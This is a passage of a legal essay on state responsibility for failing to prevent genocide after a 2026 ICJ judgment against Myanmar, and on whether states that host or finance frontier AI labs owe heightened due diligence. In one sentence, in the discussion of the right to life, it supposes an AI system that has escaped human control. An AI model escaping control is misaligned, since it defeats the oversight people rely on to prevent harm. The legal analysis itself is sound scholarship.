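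Aceris Law reports that the Court kept its 2007 standards of proof, which require a high level of certainty for a failure to prevent genocide. The Gambia therefore had to show with a high level of certainty that there was a serious risk of genocide by the civilians and that Myanmar had failed to respond. It did not have to show that genocide was certain, because the duty arises when there is a serious risk.

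Because Myanmar had withheld co-operation, the Court was readier to draw inferences about matters largely or exclusively within Myanmar's knowledge, though it did not reverse the burden of proof. A claimant suing an outside supporter might ask for the same treatment, since the supporter usually holds the intelligence reports and export files. But the Court was responding to Myanmar's conduct, and it would have less reason to take this approach with a government that handed over its files.

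### Whether a genocide must occur

Under the 2007 rule, two governments could ignore equally serious warnings and only one would be in breach, because a government breaches the duty only if the people it failed to restrain go on to commit genocide or another act punishable under Article III of the Convention, such as attempt or incitement.

The majority in 2026 knowingly departed from that rule. According to N1's *Presuda ICY-a o obvezi sprječavanja genocida drastično mijenja međunarodno pravo*, a Croatian account of a *Guardian* report, they held that a state can be responsible for breaching the duty to prevent without a finding that genocide has been committed. Frulli writes that a claimant must still prove that the state knew of a serious risk, had the means to counter it, and manifestly failed to use them. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, also reads the Court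 as recognising that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide.

Tom Dannenbaum, a law professor at Stanford quoted by N1, infers that a state could be in breach for doing nothing about a serious risk, even if no genocide followed. He also infers that a court could find that a state had failed in its duty without deciding whether a genocide had taken place. This second point matters when the alleged perpetrator is not before the court or the evidence of intent is incomplete. If this rule had applied in 2015, the judges could not have dismissed Croatia's prevention claim merely because genocidal intent was unproven. They would have had to ask what risk Serbia knew of and what it could have done.

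A state defending itself might still argue for a narrower reading. The Court spoke of a *finding* that genocide has been committed, which might mean only that governments cannot wait for a judgment, while the judges who eventually hear the case must still be satisfied that a genocide took place. Eirik Bjorge of Bristol University, whom N1 also quotes, also refers to a finding when he says that the responsibility of a third state, such as the United Kingdom, does not depend on a prior finding by the Court. The facts leave some room for this reading too, because Myanmar's army was committing genocide in the same district at the same time, so the Court did not have to deal with a risk that never became a genocide.

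The broader reading is nonetheless more convincing. The Court held Myanmar responsible for failing to prevent the acts of civilians whose genocidal intent it could not establish, which is hard to explain if a breach still requires a genocide by the people the state failed to restrain. Judge Peter Tomka, one of the change's main critics on the bench, had voted in 2007 against finding Serbia in breach of the duty. According to N1, he described the change as a kind of revolution, which he would have had little reason to do if the majority had merely told governments not to wait for a ruling.

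Tomka warned that the change could politicise the Court and encourage states to bring cases to obtain orders. He also feared that it could place more responsibility on powerful states to intervene, because others would regard them as having more influence and a greater ability to deter. This second concern is an objection to the heightened duty itself. The Court had already made the duty depend on influence in 2007, but a powerful state could then be in breach only if genocide followed. Serious risks are more common than genocides, and a state with links in many regions will have influence over more of them. The change therefore adds most to the exposure of the most influential states.

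States still need not intervene everywhere, because the 2007 test limits the duty to lawful means and responsibility to manifest failures. Tomka's concern about the number of cases is harder to answer, because since 2022 any party to the Convention can sue another without having been harmed itself, if the Court has jurisdiction. A state can now do so without alleging that a genocide has occurred.

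Proving that there was a serious risk will also be difficult when no massacre followed. After a massacre, judges can look back at the warnings that preceded it. Without one, the accused government can say that the danger was never serious, or that its own quiet diplomacy helped to avert it. The Court did not have to choose between such explanations in Myanmar's case.

There would also be little to compensate. Bosnia received no compensation even though a genocide had taken place, and if no genocide follows, there are no losses from genocide to repair. The claimant could still obtain a declaration that the state was in breach and, if the danger continued, an order to stop neglecting it. Such an order could be more useful than compensation awarded years later, and Tomka expects more states to seek orders of this kind.

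The 2026 ruling also brings the duty to prevent closer to Boutin's approach to military AI, under which a state can be responsible before any harm occurs. The duty remains narrower, because it applies only where there is a serious risk of genocide.

### Germany and the United Arab Emirates as outside supporters

A territorial state can send police, disarm attackers and arrest them, but an outside supporter usually has no such powers. It can threaten to withhold supplies, withdraw political backing or press the recipient's leaders in private. The effect depends on how badly the recipient needs its help and whether others would replace it. The Court's 2007 ruling that futility is no defence matters most to outside supporters.

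Nicaragua's case against Germany, filed on 1 March 2024, could show what the test requires of states that support a state accused of genocide. *International Court of Justice to hear Germany's objections* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Nicaragua argues there has been a recognised risk of genocide against the Palestinian people, above all in Gaza, since the war there began in October 2023. Nicaragua accuses Germany of facilitating genocide by giving Israel political, financial and military support and by withdrawing funds from UNRWA, the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees. According to JNS's *International Court of Justice to hear Germany’s challenge*, Nicaragua also argues that Germany has in any case failed to do everything possible to prevent genocide. This second claim would remain even if Germany's aid did not amount to complicity. Israel denies committing genocide, and Germany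 says that its support for Israel does not violate international law.

On 30 April 2024 the Court refused Nicaragua's request for interim orders that Germany stop its military exports to Israel and restore its funding for UNRWA. Germany had argued that only a small part of its export licences involved weapons and that it was still sending humanitarian aid to Gaza through other organisations. The Court did not decide whether Germany was in breach, and it declined to strike out the case. It also reminded states of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties to a conflict. Yeni Şafak's *Germany challenges ICJ jurisdiction in Nicaragua genocide case* describes this reminder as a warning that states supplying weapons to places where genocide occurs could bear responsibility.

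Germany suspended approval of export licences for weapons that Israel could use in Gaza from 8 August to 23 November 2025, and resumed approvals after a ceasefire agreement in October. Yeni Şafak, citing the magazine *Der Spiegel*, reports that manufacturers then received licences for military equipment worth €800 million between January and June 2026. Germany could present the suspension as an effort to reduce the risk, but Nicaragua could say that it shows what Germany was able to do all along. The Court reasoned similarly in the Tehran case, where it judged Iran's means by what its police had done on other occasions. The licence figures alone do not show how far German supplies affected Israel's decisions.

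No court has yet weighed this evidence. Germany objected to the Court's jurisdiction on 21 October 2025, which suspended the proceedings on the merits, and the judges heard the objections from 7 to 10 September 2026. McIntyre (2026), in *Schrödinger's Breach*, says that the case has raised some particularly knotty procedural questions. Germany argued, among other things, that no legal dispute existed between the two states when Nicaragua sued, and that Israel was not a party to the case. The Court does not decide a claim if it would first have to rule on whether a state that has not consented to the proceedings acted lawfully, a principle it applied in *Monetary Gold* (1954). Germany said that the judges would have to rule on Israel's conduct before they could judge Germany's. Nicaragua replied that its claims concern Germany's own, independent obligations.

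The Myanmar judgment came ten weeks after those hearings and strengthens Nicaragua's reply on prevention. N1 reports that Daniela Huber, a political scientist at Roma Tre University, told the *Guardian* that Germany's responsibility under the Convention no longer necessarily depends on whether Israel's conduct in Gaza is genocide. She thinks this leaves less room to dismiss the case merely because Israel is absent. But the judges would still have to examine what Israel's forces did to decide whether there was a serious risk of genocide, and Germany can argue that this amounts to judging Israel in its absence. The claims that Germany assisted unlawful acts gain less from the judgment, because they still depend on those acts being unlawful. In late November 2026 the Court had not ruled on the objections, and N1 expected a decision before the end of the year.

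Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates resembled Bosnia's more closely. Sudan accused the Emirates of arming the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting the Sudanese army, and so being complicit in genocide against the Masalit people of Darfur. The Emirates denied this. The Court dismissed the case in May 2025 without ruling on the accusations, because the Emirates had joined the Convention with a reservation to Article IX, the clause that gives the Court jurisdiction. Improve the News' *ICJ dismisses Sudan's genocide case against UAE* reports the complaint that such reservations let states escape scrutiny and the reply that the Court was right to respect the limits of state consent. The United States and China, which host most of the frontier labs, also have reservations to Article IX. They still have the duty to prevent genocide, but another state could not take either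 of them to the Court under the Convention without that country's agreement.

### Arms exports in national courts

National courts have also heard challenges to arms exports but have so far said little about the test. In June 2025 the High Court in London rejected a claim against the British government by Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation. The government had suspended some arms licences for Israel but still allowed British parts for F-35 fighter jets to enter an international pool that could supply Israel. Al-Haq relied partly on the Genocide Convention. The judges held that a domestic court could not decide whether the government had breached its duty under that treaty, and that the decision on the parts belonged to ministers answerable to Parliament.

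In October 2025 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands told the Dutch government to reconsider its licence for sending F-35 parts to Israel. The court based its decision on European export rules, which require a government to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the recipient will use the goods in serious violations of the laws of war. These rules concern the destination and possible use of particular goods, while the duty to prevent genocide concerns all of a state's influence. A government might therefore refuse every doubtful licence and still have to use its diplomatic or financial links to help prevent genocide.

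The Myanmar judgment bears more directly on how a government forms its view of the danger. According to N1, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the BBC soon after the judgment that the United Kingdom had never made its own legal assessments ahead of a court's decision. Bjorge expects him to change that policy. It may be reasonable diplomacy for a government not to say whether a genocide has occurred, but if it also declines to assess the risk, it cannot know whether its duty has begun. Under the 2007 test, a court would judge it by what it should normally have learned.

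### What no court has decided

The Court's main cases on alleged failures to prevent genocide since 2007 are few:

| Case | Position of the accused state | Outcome on prevention |
|---|---|---|
| *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* | Outside supporter | Breach (2007) |
| *Croatia v. Serbia* | Outside supporter | Claim failed because no genocide was proved (2015) |
| *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* | Alleged outside supporter | Dismissed for lack of jurisdiction (2025) |
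| *The Gambia v. Myanmar* | Territorial state | Breach (2026) |
| *Nicaragua v. Germany* | Outside supporter | No ruling on the merits |
| *South Africa v. Israel* | Accused of committing genocide itself | No ruling on the merits |

Serbia is therefore still the only outside state that the Court has found in breach of the duty to prevent, and the British and Dutch rulings did not find another. No judgment shows how much influence a more distant supporter must have before its inaction becomes a manifest failure. Serbia's links with the perpetrators were exceptionally close, and Myanmar's influence came mainly from governing the place where the violence happened.

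The Court has also not judged a state that made a real but inadequate effort. Serbia showed no initiative, and Myanmar did not use the means it had to restrain the civilians. If the case against Germany reaches the merits, the Court may have to decide whether temporarily suspending some licences was enough. It would then have to say more than it did in 2007 about what the duty requires in practice.

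Both times the Court found a breach, the state also had links with the people who carried out the violence. The Court has not considered a state whose influence is over a company that makes something those people might use.

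## The view that influence over a lab raises a state's duty

To show that a government owes more care because of its influence over a frontier lab, a lawyer has to go beyond the genocide cases and draw on rules from other parts of international law. No court has done this, and no scholar appears to have done it for frontier labs. The argument would have three premises and a conclusion:

1. States owe due diligence over private activities that may gravely harm other states or their people.
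2. The diligence a state owes rises with its capacity to prevent the harm and with the gravity of the harm.
3. Host and financing states have an unusual capacity to affect what frontier labs do.
4. Host and financing states therefore owe more diligence over frontier labs than other states do.

To test these claims, suppose a lab has its offices and computers in country A, and the government of country B owns a tenth of the lab's shares. A criminal group in country C uses the lab's model to shut down hospitals in country D. The question is whether country A, as a host state, or country B, as a financing state, owed country D more than a government with no connection to the lab did.

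### Due diligence over private companies

For harms other than genocide, the first premise rests on older rules about territory. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned approaching ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights.

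Another rule, usually called the no-harm principle, requires a state to try to prevent significant harm to other states from activities on its territory, even lawful ones. It goes back to a dispute over a private company's smelter at Trail, in western Canada, whose fumes damaged land across the border in the United States. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible.

Coco and Dias (2024), in *Handle with Care*, apply both rules to AI. The Corfu Channel rule requires that a state knew, or should have known, of the harmful act. They argue that governments can often be taken to know, because AI systems' failures in situations they were not trained for are well documented. If a state lets companies on its territory use facial recognition software on ethnic groups abroad that it was never trained to recognise, the state should have foreseen the resulting harm. The no-harm principle requires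 less knowledge. The existence of a risk can be enough, and states must keep up with scientific developments that may reveal one. The principle covers activities with a small chance of disastrous harm and those with a large chance of significant harm.

Applying these rules to frontier labs has two weaknesses. The International Law Commission's articles on preventing cross-border harm, which restate much of the no-harm principle, cover only physical uses of territory and only physical effects abroad. Coco and Dias reply that the principle is wider than the Commission's text. Its origins include disputes about weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and states have sometimes applied it to non-physical losses, such as lost revenue. Their reply is plausible, but it relies on scattered practice. The case would be easier if AI caused physical harm, though the activity behind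 the harm would still be developing or running software.

The other weakness is that other people act between the lab and the harm. The Trail fumes drifted straight from the smelter to the damaged land, whereas the criminals in the example chose to attack from country C. If they sent requests to a model running on computers in country A, country D could argue that the attack came partly from A's territory. If the lab had published the model for anyone to download and the criminals ran their own copy, A's territory was only where the model was made. Neither of the old cases involved a product that other people misused abroad.

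The International Court of Justice updated the law on private companies in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. Advisory opinions are not binding, but they carry great weight as statements of the law, and this one was unanimous. The Court held that the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment extends to the climate. A state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The wrongful act is the state's own inaction, as it was for Iran in the first days of the embassy seizure.

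The opinion is useful to supporters of a heightened duty for two reasons. First, it deals with greenhouse gases, which come from countless sources and do damage everywhere, rather than with one smelter harming one neighbour. Second, it mentions public support for private business, listing fossil fuel exploration licences and subsidies among the ways a state might fail to protect the climate (paragraph 427). A government that subsidises a dangerous industry therefore cannot treat the subsidy as irrelevant to its diligence.

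But the opinion concerns environmental harm, on which there are many treaties, decades of state practice and a broad scientific consensus. Frontier AI has much less of each. The passage on subsidies also does not address money that a government puts into a company abroad. It helps country D against A if A subsidised the lab as well as hosting it, but much less against B.

### Precaution and the right to life

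Scientists disagree about whether the worst dangers of AI are real, which makes it harder to say what a diligent government should do about them. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, try to solve this problem for human extinction, the most extreme danger. They accept that nobody can state its probability and that most experts who raise it do not call it likely, but argue that states must regulate anyway.

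Druzin and colleagues begin their argument with the precautionary principle, which developed in environmental law. Under this principle, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not delay preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain. Druzin and colleagues regard it as a general principle of international law, no longer limited to the environment. They connect it to due diligence through a 2011 advisory opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The Chamber said that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of risk, even where the scientific evidence is insufficient.

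They then turn to the right to life, which the main human rights treaties protect and which they also regard as customary law. The right forbids a state to kill arbitrarily, but it also requires a state to protect people from threats created by others. AI companies have no direct obligations under human rights law, so this protective duty has to do the work. Druzin and colleagues rely on several developments in it:

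- The threat need not come from a person. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to natural disasters, and they argue that it would equally cover an AI system that had escaped human control.
- The threat need not be immediate. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires states to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats and says that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies.
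- The victims need not be in the state's own territory. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities originating in their territory or under their authority or effective control.

They derive the content of the duty from the European cases on dangerous activities, such as running a waste site near people's homes. A state must keep assessing the risk and must have laws governing how the activity is licensed, set up, operated, secured and supervised. If people are killed, it must investigate and hold those at fault to account. They go further and suggest that governments should not allow AI products onto the market until developers can show that they understand the possible harms, including any threat of extinction.

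They acknowledge that some of this is contested. Reversing the burden of proof, so that developers must prove safety, does not yet have enough international support, and they note that the International Court of Justice declined to read precaution that way in a 2010 case about pulp mills. On a weaker reading, the precautionary principle permits governments to regulate under uncertainty but does not oblige them to. They also answer critics who say that speculative fears should not outweigh AI's concrete benefits by pointing out that Cass Sunstein, the American legal scholar whose attack on the principle these critics often cite, accepts a version of it for potential catastrophes to which no one can assign a probability.

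*Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) gives this view less support than it appears to. Proponents cite the case, in which Torres Strait islanders complained about rising seas, to show that a threat ten or fifteen years away can engage the right to life. The Human Rights Committee considered that threat but did not find that Australia had violated the right to life, because it thought there was still time for protective measures. It found violations of other rights instead. A government that hosts a lab could likewise argue that there is still time to protect people from an AI system that does not yet exist.

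The treaties also bind the main host states unevenly. The United States has joined the Covenant but has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee, and China has signed the Covenant without ratifying it. Neither is subject to the European or the Inter-American Court. Druzin and colleagues present human rights bodies as a practical place to test the duty, but this is more realistic for labs in Britain or France than for American or Chinese ones.

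The more important limit for the argument about influence is that their duty falls on states from whose territory or jurisdiction the threat comes. It would bind country A, and might bind it strictly, but they don't argue that a government with more influence over a lab has a greater duty. Country B, like every other state, would have the general duty to co-operate that they also derive from precaution.

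### How gravity and capacity raise the standard

The second premise has better support, especially on the gravity of harm. Coco and Dias quote the International Law Commission's commentary on cross-border harm, under which graver harm requires greater care to prevent. They apply this to autonomous weapons and to AI that controls power systems, particularly in nuclear facilities, where even a slight chance of error calls for the utmost care. In its climate opinion, the Court likewise measured risk by both the likelihood and the severity of harm. If frontier models could help someone cause mass deaths, governments that supervise their makers should be held to nearly the highest standard of care.

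According to the climate opinion, the diligence required of states rises as they develop economically and become more capable. Limited means may excuse a poor state from doing as much as a rich one, but do not exempt it altogether. Coco and Dias similarly argue that, on AI, states need only do what they reasonably can, but must acquire at least the minimum government machinery needed to do it. A state that hosts a lab could not defend itself by saying that it had no officials who understood the technology.

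However, capacity in the climate opinion means chiefly a state's wealth, technology and administration, which determine how much it can do about emissions it is already responsible for. In the 2007 judgment, capacity means influence over particular people. A rich country with no ties to a lab has a great deal of the first kind and perhaps none of the second. The claim that host and financing states owe more than other rich states depends on the second kind, so the climate opinion does not support it.

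The Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 opinion also suggests a reason for caution. A private company may mine the deep seabed only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsoring state must exercise due diligence over the company. The Chamber held that developing countries generally have the same obligations as other sponsoring states, partly because companies from rich countries might otherwise set up in poorer ones to escape strict rules. It allowed some variation in how states apply precaution. Similarly, if a country with few experts and a small budget owed little diligence over AI labs, it would be an attractive place for them to build data centres.

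A test of influence handles this problem better than a test of wealth. A small country that attracted a lab would gain influence over it, whatever the country's income, and its duty would rise. Because it issues the lab's permits and could withdraw them, it would have to do more than a richer state on another continent. This is perhaps the best practical reason for extending the 2007 test to AI.

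Van den Herik and Irving (2018), in *Due Diligence and the Obligation to Prevent Genocide and Crimes Against Humanity*, give the fullest account of how states' duties vary with their influence under the 2007 test. They add to the Court's short list of factors, drawing partly on an earlier commentary by Christian Tams. Economic ties can create influence by making one party dependent on another. Regular contact lets a government reach the right people in time. Former colonial relations and membership of a regional organisation may also count. Van den Herik and Irving would consider a state's links with the victims as well as the perpetrators, for instance through a diaspora, since these may give it other ways to help.

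Economic ties are the factor that matters most for financing states. Country B has no police or courts in country A, but the lab may depend on country B's money. Van den Herik and Irving are also willing to count links with victims, which shows that the idea of influence can extend beyond a state's relationship with the perpetrator. If those links can count, it is hard to see why links with a company that supplies the perpetrators should not.

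They also notice the awkward possibility that a state does its duty by cutting ties, and so reduces its influence and its future duty. Nikolaos van Dam, a former Dutch diplomat, has argued that Western governments lost their influence over Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, by imposing sanctions. In the case of a lab, country B might protest at unsafe conduct by selling its shares, perhaps to a government that cared less. This would reduce B's duty without making D any safer. A government might also decline to buy shares so as not to take on the duty. Anyone applying an influence test would therefore have to judge the decision to give up influence as well as the use of whatever influence remained.

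### Common Article 1 and influence abroad

Supporters of the argument need a rule outside the Genocide Convention that requires states to use their influence over people beyond their borders. The best candidate is Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, the law-of-war treaties that protect wounded and captured soldiers and civilians. In this shared article, states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions in all circumstances.

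Roscini explains in *Military AI and Common Article 1*, published on the blog *Opinio Juris* in July 2026, that states must certainly ensure that their own forces respect the law of war, and must also take reasonable measures to ensure that people and companies under their jurisdiction do so. Whether they must do anything about warring parties elsewhere is controversial. The International Committee of the Red Cross, several states and a growing number of scholars hold that states must use whatever influence they have to prevent or end violations. The International Court of Justice leaned this way in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel built in occupied Palestinian territory, when it said that the obligation to ensure respect for the law binds every party to the Conventions, whether or not it is a party to the conflict. Other lawyers reject this reading.

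Roscini does not try to settle the dispute, but assumes that the wider reading is right and considers what would follow for military AI. States would have to refrain from supplying AI systems, expertise or intelligence where there was a foreseeable risk that the recipient would use them unlawfully. They would also have to use diplomatic pressure and other lawful means to stop violations involving AI. What is reasonable would depend on how much influence could be expected in the circumstances. This standard is very close to the 2007 test, although he does not mention the judgment.

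He discusses technology companies under the less controversial heading. In his view, a state should require the companies under its jurisdiction to assess their military systems against the law of war while designing them, and to tell military users what the systems can and cannot do. It should write similar demands into its procurement contracts and examine the risks before it allows exports. These measures apply to a foreign company only if the state buys from it.

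Coco and Dias go further. On their reading, a state must prevent violations by private entities over which it has authority "or reasonable influence, including abroad", as far as is feasible. If the lab were selling targeting software to an army that bombed civilians, country B would therefore have to use its shareholding, as far as it reasonably could, to stop the sales or attach conditions to them, even though the lab was in country A.

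They make only limited use of the 2007 judgment, however. They rely on the Red Cross commentary on the Geneva Conventions for the point about influence abroad, and cite paragraph 430 of the judgment by analogy for the qualification that the duty is limited to what is feasible. They do not say that a state with more influence over a company has a greater duty than a state with less, although this would be a natural reading of the paragraph they cite.

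They also use the 2007 judgment to limit the duty. In their 2021 chapter, they say that a state breaches Common Article 1 only if the harm actually occurs, partly because the Court had said the same about genocide. Since the Myanmar judgment of November 2026, the comparison with genocide counts against their view, but the International Law Commission's general rule, on which they also rely, still supports it.

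On the wider reading of Common Article 1, an influence test applies beyond genocide. But the article covers only violations of the law of war. It would not cover the attack on the hospitals in country D, which was an ordinary crime committed in peacetime, and most of the harms that worry people about frontier AI are of this kind.

### What host and financing states can do

Whether host and financing states have an unusual capacity to affect frontier labs is mostly a question of fact, and the answer varies by lab. The law helps determine which links between a state and a lab count. Capacity is easier to establish for host states because theirs consists largely of legal powers. They can pass laws that bind the lab, inspect it, license it and restrict its exports. The climate opinion treats the regulation of private companies as a central part of diligence, and all the AI scholars discussed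 here agree that a state must regulate the developers within its jurisdiction.

Many AI companies operate across several countries, and Boutin anticipates that each government may say another is better placed to regulate them. She replies that each state's duty covers only companies within its jurisdiction, such as those with a base there, and requires only reasonable efforts, so a company's international operations do not excuse a state's inaction. Nor can states confine their attention to arms manufacturers, since much AI with military uses comes from companies outside the defence industry. By the same reasoning, every host state of a frontier lab would have a duty, and under an influence test the state with the most effective powers would have the greatest duty.

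The view is harder to apply to states that finance labs. Boutin and Roscini both treat government purchasing as a chance for states to demand compliance. Boutin says that a government must ask its supplier how an AI system was developed and must test the system, and that wilful blindness is no excuse. This duty covers only the system the government is buying and does not make the government answerable for the supplier's other products or customers.

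In its 2007 judgment, the Court took a broader view of financial ties. Belgrade's links with the Bosnian Serb army included pay and supplies, and the Court considered what Belgrade could do with all its links together. Under that approach, a government that is a large customer of a lab would have to consider using its contracts to influence the lab's conduct in general if a danger were serious enough.

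A state's influence also depends on the kind of finance it provides. Belgrade could have stopped sending ammunition, but could not take back what the army had inherited. Similarly, a government that has already paid for its shares in a lab cannot usually withdraw the money, though it can sell the shares or, if they carry votes, vote. A government whose grants or purchases the lab needs next year has a more effective threat. Supporters of the heightened duty would do better to look at what a state can still withhold than at how much it has spent. In the example, country B's tenth of the shares might give it less influence than another state has through a contract it is about to renew.

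### The step that is missing from the literature

The existing work on AI covers parts of the argument, from different starting points:

| Work | Subject | Main rules relied on | Use of the 2007 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coco and Dias | Military and civilian AI | Corfu Channel, no-harm, law of war, human rights | Cited by analogy, mainly for its limits |
| Druzin and colleagues | Risk of human extinction from AI | Precautionary principle, right to life | Not the basis of the argument |
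| Boutin | Military AI | State responsibility, law of war, Corfu Channel, human rights | Not the basis of the argument |
| Roscini | Military AI | Common Article 1 | Not mentioned |
| Van den Herik and Irving | Genocide and crimes against humanity | The 2007 test | Central |

Van den Herik and Irving come closest to applying the 2007 test to technology companies. They note that social media platforms can influence and regulate what their users say, and that algorithms that reward angry posts can encourage extremism. Facebook carried a surge of hate speech in Myanmar before the violence of 2017. They suggest that capacity to influence might one day support a duty on the companies themselves, but they do not ask whether a company's home government has a greater duty because of its influence over the company.

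So the conclusion that host and financing states owe a heightened duty over frontier labs is a reconstruction from the works cited above, none of which states it. It also extends the 2007 test from influence over people who do harm to influence over a company whose product they use. The test itself concerns influence over the perpetrators, and a lab will seldom be one of them.

A modest version of this view leaves the Genocide Convention as it is. If an army planning or committing genocide relies on a lab's model to identify its victims, the duty to prevent could require a host state to order the lab to cut the army off, and a financing state to press the lab to do so. The lab itself need not intend genocide. Its service would be comparable to the ammunition supplied in Bosnia, except that the government would have to act through a company instead of stopping its own deliveries. The Court's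 words about influencing the perpetrators can cover this, because depriving an army of something it needs is a way of influencing it.

This modest version is persuasive. Its main uncertainty is practical, because an outside government would need to know who was using the model, and for what purpose, before it had a reason to intervene. This version would also apply only where the danger was genocide, so it would not protect the hospitals in country D.

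A more ambitious version of this view would apply the same scale of influence to any grave harm that a frontier model might cause. This would change fairly little for host states. Country A arguably already owes diligence over private activities on its territory, so the question would be whether its influence over the lab makes that duty stricter. The standard of diligence already varies with a state's means and the gravity of the danger, so adding influence would be a natural development, although the Court said in 2007 that it was not setting a general rule for all duties to prevent.

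For country B the change would be much larger. In the 2007 judgment, Serbia's duty came from Article I of the Convention, which binds every party, and its influence determined only how much it had to do. Outside genocide and the law of war, B would first need some duty to country D over what a foreign company does, and neither the Corfu Channel rule nor the no-harm principle gives B one merely because it owns shares in that company. The climate opinion's remark about subsidies comes closest to supporting such a duty, but it would have to be extended to public money spent on companies abroad and to harms other than environmental damage.

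## The view that the test belongs to genocide alone

Some lawyers argue that the 2007 test applies only to the duty to prevent genocide in Article I of the Genocide Convention, and that no treaty contains a similar promise about AI. If they are right, neither country A nor country B owed the hospitals in country D anything under the test, however much influence they had over the lab.

### Paragraph 429

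In paragraph 429, just before setting out its test, the International Court of Justice noted that several other treaties also oblige states to prevent certain acts, including the conventions against torture and terrorist bombings. It said that the content of such a duty varies with the wording of the treaty and the nature of the acts, and that its decision did not "purport to establish a general jurisprudence" for every rule of this kind.

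The torture convention requires each state to prevent torture "in any territory under its jurisdiction", and the bombings convention requires states to counter preparations on their own territory. A judge who applied the influence test to either treaty would add duties abroad that the drafters left out. The test makes up for the lack of a territorial limit in Article I of the Genocide Convention, but most duties to prevent already have such a limit.

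However, supporters of a wider duty can also cite paragraph 429, where the Court said it was not deciding whether states have a general obligation, apart from particular treaties, to prevent others from violating certain basic norms. The 2007 judgment is therefore not authority for a general duty, but it does not show that no such duty exists.

### Why genocide might be a special case

One argument for confining the test to genocide is the gravity of the crime. In a 1951 advisory opinion on the Convention, the Court described genocide as denying entire human groups the right to exist. A duty with no territorial limit is a heavy burden, because a government may have to respond to events on another continent in which it had no part. States may have accepted this burden for a crime this grave without meaning to accept it for cyberattacks or industrial accidents.

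Crimes against humanity, such as murder or extermination in a widespread attack on civilians, can kill as many people as genocide, so gravity alone does not explain the difference. In 2019 the International Law Commission completed draft articles for a treaty on those crimes, under which states would undertake to prevent them. The United Nations General Assembly has since agreed to hold a conference in 2028 and 2029 to negotiate the treaty. This supports the narrow view in one respect, since states that want a further duty to prevent are negotiating a text for it.

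The argument from intent is stronger. Genocide requires people who mean to destroy a group, and the 2007 test is about influencing such people. A government can threaten them, bargain with them or cut off their supplies. The engineers behind an AI accident have no such intent to give up, and they need competent supervision. A government can supervise them through licensing and inspection, but its ability to do so depends on its legal powers over the company and has little to do with the kind of links that gave Belgrade influence over Mladić.

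No AI treaty has an equivalent of Article I. The closest is the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI, whose parties agree to address risks from AI, including risks from private companies. It does not oblige a state to stop people abroad from misusing a model, and it does not make a state's obligations depend on its influence over the model's maker.

### The dispute over a general duty

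If international law already required states to prevent every kind of harm to other states, supporters of a heightened duty would not need an AI treaty. They could start from that general duty and use a state's influence to determine how much it required. *A general obligation of due diligence in international law?*, a 2024 post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, argues that no such general duty exists.

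Much of the disagreement is about the Corfu Channel case. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an academic guide to the law on cyber operations prepared at the initiative of a NATO-accredited research centre, treats the Court's sentence about a state's territory as the source of a general principle of due diligence. Coco and Dias draw on several separate rules, but a post on EJIL: Talk! objects that two of them, the Corfu Channel rule and the no-harm principle, amount to the same general duty under another name.

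The post reads the sentence in context. The United Kingdom had argued that Albania should have given notice of the mines under a Hague Convention of 1907. That treaty applied only in wartime, so the judges relied on three general principles: elementary considerations of humanity, freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. They did not develop any of the three. The case was about ships passing through a strait, and the post sees no sign that the Court meant to create a rule for every activity. It also says that the Court had never since relied on such a universal source. The climate opinion of 2025 came after the post, but the duty it applied concerned the environment.

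The Corfu Channel sentence also forbids a state to *knowingly allow* harmful acts, which the post distinguishes from a duty to prevent them. The rule can still require a state to act, since Albania lost for failing to warn ships of a danger it must have known about. But it does not clearly require precautions before a state knows of a particular danger. The *Tallinn Manual* takes a similar position: a state must end harmful cyber operations from its territory, but need not take general preventive steps against them. In the example, country A would have to act once it knew that criminals were attacking hospitals through computers on its territory. It would not have to test the model before release, which is the kind of care most people who want more from host states have in mind.

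The post also discusses how far a general duty would reach. A bank failure, a news broadcast, an epidemic or a flow of refugees can start in one state and harm another. The post raises the possibility that the United States would have to prevent the use of ChatGPT for harassment, crime or political disinformation abroad, and that China would have to do the same for TikTok. If so, a state harmed by such a service could accuse the host state of a wrongful act and take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending its obligations under a trade agreement. According to the post, this could escalate conflicts.

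Some of these examples are less troubling than they look. The Corfu Channel rule covers acts contrary to other states' rights, and a bank failure can ruin foreign investors without violating any state's rights. Due diligence also requires only reasonable efforts. The concern about countermeasures is more serious for AI. A government that believed a foreign model had helped criminals attack its hospitals could retaliate based on its own view of what the host state should have done, years before any court ruled.

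Specialists outside the cyberspace debate largely share these doubts. A post on EJIL: Talk! cites Heike Krieger and Anne Peters, Neil McDonald, and Alice Ollino as rejecting a general obligation of due diligence. Krieger and Peters add that a general principle would require states to justify choosing another standard, such as strict liability for some especially dangerous activity. The post also raises the question of why states would spend years negotiating specific due diligence duties, including those now under discussion for business and human rights, if a general one already applied.

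### What states have said about cyberspace

A general duty could also arise from custom, which forms when states widely follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Cyberspace is the best place to look for such a belief, because many governments have published their views on whether they must stop harmful operations by private hackers on their territory. By May 2024, according to EJIL: Talk!, their positions were as follows:

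| Position | States |
|---|---|
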